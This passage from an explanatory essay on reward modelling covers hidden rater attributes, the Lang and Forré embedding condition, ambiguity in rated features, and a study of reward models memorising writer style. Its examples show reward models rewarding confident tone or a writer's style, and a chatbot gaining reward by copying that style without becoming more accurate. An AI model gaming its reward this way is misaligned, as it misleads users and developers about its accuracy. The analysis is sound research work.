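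In their example, customers at a teashop want something warm, sweet and filling. For a customer with given weights, a slice of cake is worth 5.7 after subtracting its price and a plate of biscuits 2.8, but the two together are worth only 4.3, because both are sweet and filling and each further amount of an attribute adds less value. Tea and cake complement each other and are worth 6.1 together, which makes them the most likely order, with a probability of 36%. With real data, the researcher infers attributes from what people buy together. If people who buy cake rarely add biscuits, the two probably have similar attributes.

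There are far too many possible baskets for ordinary maximum likelihood. The method therefore compares each actual basket with a short list of simulated alternatives, and Lanier and colleagues prove that the estimates still converge to the right values if the list is drawn in a suitable way. The method needs data on prices and on repeated purchases by the same consumers, which supermarket loyalty cards provide for thousands of products and hundreds of thousands of purchases.

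For chatbots, the equivalent data would be judgments from many identified raters, each of whom judges several of the same responses. Because the attributes would be inferred from the raters' choices, they could include anything that raters noticed, even facts that are not in the text. But like the constant for each car, they exist only for responses that people have already judged. The personalised reward models described earlier instead compute their shared features from the text, so they can score a new response, but only on what its text contains.

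### When the answer is outside the text

No embedding of the text can show whether the pharmacy is open, because the reply reads the same at noon on Tuesday and late on Sunday. A condition from Lang and Forré covers this case. Let f be the list of features that the rater judges by and h the learner's embedding. The embedding is good enough if there is a single matrix M such that f = Mh. This must hold both for the actual features of each behaviour and for the features that the rater believes it has, given what she saw. If her weights are w, then her utility is

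w · f = w · Mh = (Mᵀw) · h

so the learner can represent her utility exactly by putting the weights Mᵀw on its own features. Nobody has to know M or write down the rater's features, as long as such a matrix exists. Lang and Forré are hopeful that it will for very capable models, because researchers have found many human concepts in language models' internal activations by simple linear maps. For the pharmacy it can't exist, since f changes between Tuesday and Sunday while h stays the same.

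#### How much the ratings leave open

Even when an embedding is good enough, the data may not determine its weights. For most of their analysis, Lang and Forré assume that raters report numerical values and that the learner knows which features the rater believed were present. Two sets of weights then fit equally well if they give the same value to everything the rater judged. The remaining ambiguity consists of all the possible differences in the values that such weights give to actual behaviour.

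In one example, a person rates four pieces of code by whether they are valid, simple, free of syntax errors and free of security vulnerabilities. One piece has a vulnerability that she misses, so she believes none of the code is vulnerable. Her ratings are therefore compatible with any weight on vulnerabilities, and the learned reward could even favour them. Adding a fifth piece with a vulnerability that she does notice determines all four weights. She still misreads the earlier piece, but this does no harm as long as the learner takes into account that she missed the vulnerability.

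The ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the rater believed were present in the rated examples. If behaviour can vary along all 4,096 dimensions of an embedding, she must rate at least 4,096 examples whose believed features are linearly independent, and many more if her ratings are noisy. A larger embedding is more likely to contain what she cares about, but it has more weights to estimate from the ratings.

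#### More correlates to take the credit

If the omitted attribute is outside the text, a richer embedding gives the learner more features that are merely correlated with it. In the hidden-accuracy world, suppose the learner can't check accuracy but gains a feature for confident tone. Raters don't care about tone. It has a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy and none with length, and like them it has a variance of 1. The learner now estimates weights of

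(−0.5 + 2 × 0.5)/1.6 = 0.31 on length and (2 × 0.6)/1.6 = 0.75 on tone

The reward model now predicts 72% of held-out picks correctly, up from 58%, so a developer would probably consider it an improvement. But its weight on length has moved further from the true −0.5, and tone has a large weight that it shouldn't have. When two equally accurate answers differ by one unit of confidence and the reference model writes them equally often, training with λ = 0.1 favours the more confident one by about 1,800 to 1.

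Real reward models rely on such correlates. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping samples from each of two datasets, then compared its predictions for each pair when that pair was in the training sample and when it was not. In one dataset, PRISM, 21 language models had written the responses, and the identity of the writer was the strongest determinant of how well the reward model did. The input doesn't name the writer, so the reward model must have detected it from the style. On new pairs, the reward model did much worse when people had rejected a response from a language model they generally liked.

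If some models make fewer mistakes than others, a model's writing style is a useful clue to its accuracy, but a chatbot can learn that style without becoming more accurate. Verhoeven and colleagues used reward models with only one billion parameters, though they reached the same conclusions with a larger model from the same family. They did not test whether raters had used information from outside the text, so the study shows that reward models rely on correlates, but not which omitted attributes those correlates replaced.

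### Giving the learner the rater's evidence

The most direct remedy is to add the missing information to the input. For the pharmacy question, this would be the time and place it was asked and the shop's opening hours. For the Suez Canal question, it would be the page where the rater found the date, or access to a search engine.

Lang and Forré also recommend matching the inputs in the reverse case, where the learner has more information than the rater. If a camera showed the rater only part of what a robot did, they would fit the reward model to the camera's view rather than the full record. Otherwise the learner may attribute her approval to things she never saw. Once it has the weights, it can apply them to the full record. A developer could similarly fit a reward model to answers and the evidence raters had, then use the weights with better evidence later. This works only if the reward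 model can draw the right conclusions from the evidence, for example that 1859 on the page about the canal is the year digging began.

A saved page is enough to fit the weights but not to train the chatbot, which will also write about topics the page doesn't cover, such as the Panama Canal. The reward model must find evidence about new answers, so it needs the rater's tools, not just a record of what she found. Unreliable checks would make its measure of accuracy noisy, which affects the weight on length, as the table at the start of this section shows.

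The record can also create a new correlation between having a saved page and being wrong, because raters may look up a claim mainly when it seems doubtful. A learner could then give a lower score to any answer with a saved page, whatever the page says. Running the same searches for both answers in every pair would prevent this.

Some evidence is hard to collect. The person who asked about the pharmacy may have walked there and found it shut. If she reports this, the developer can include the reply's accuracy as an attribute and estimate how much she values it. But to score a reply about a different shop, the reward model would still need that shop's opening hours.
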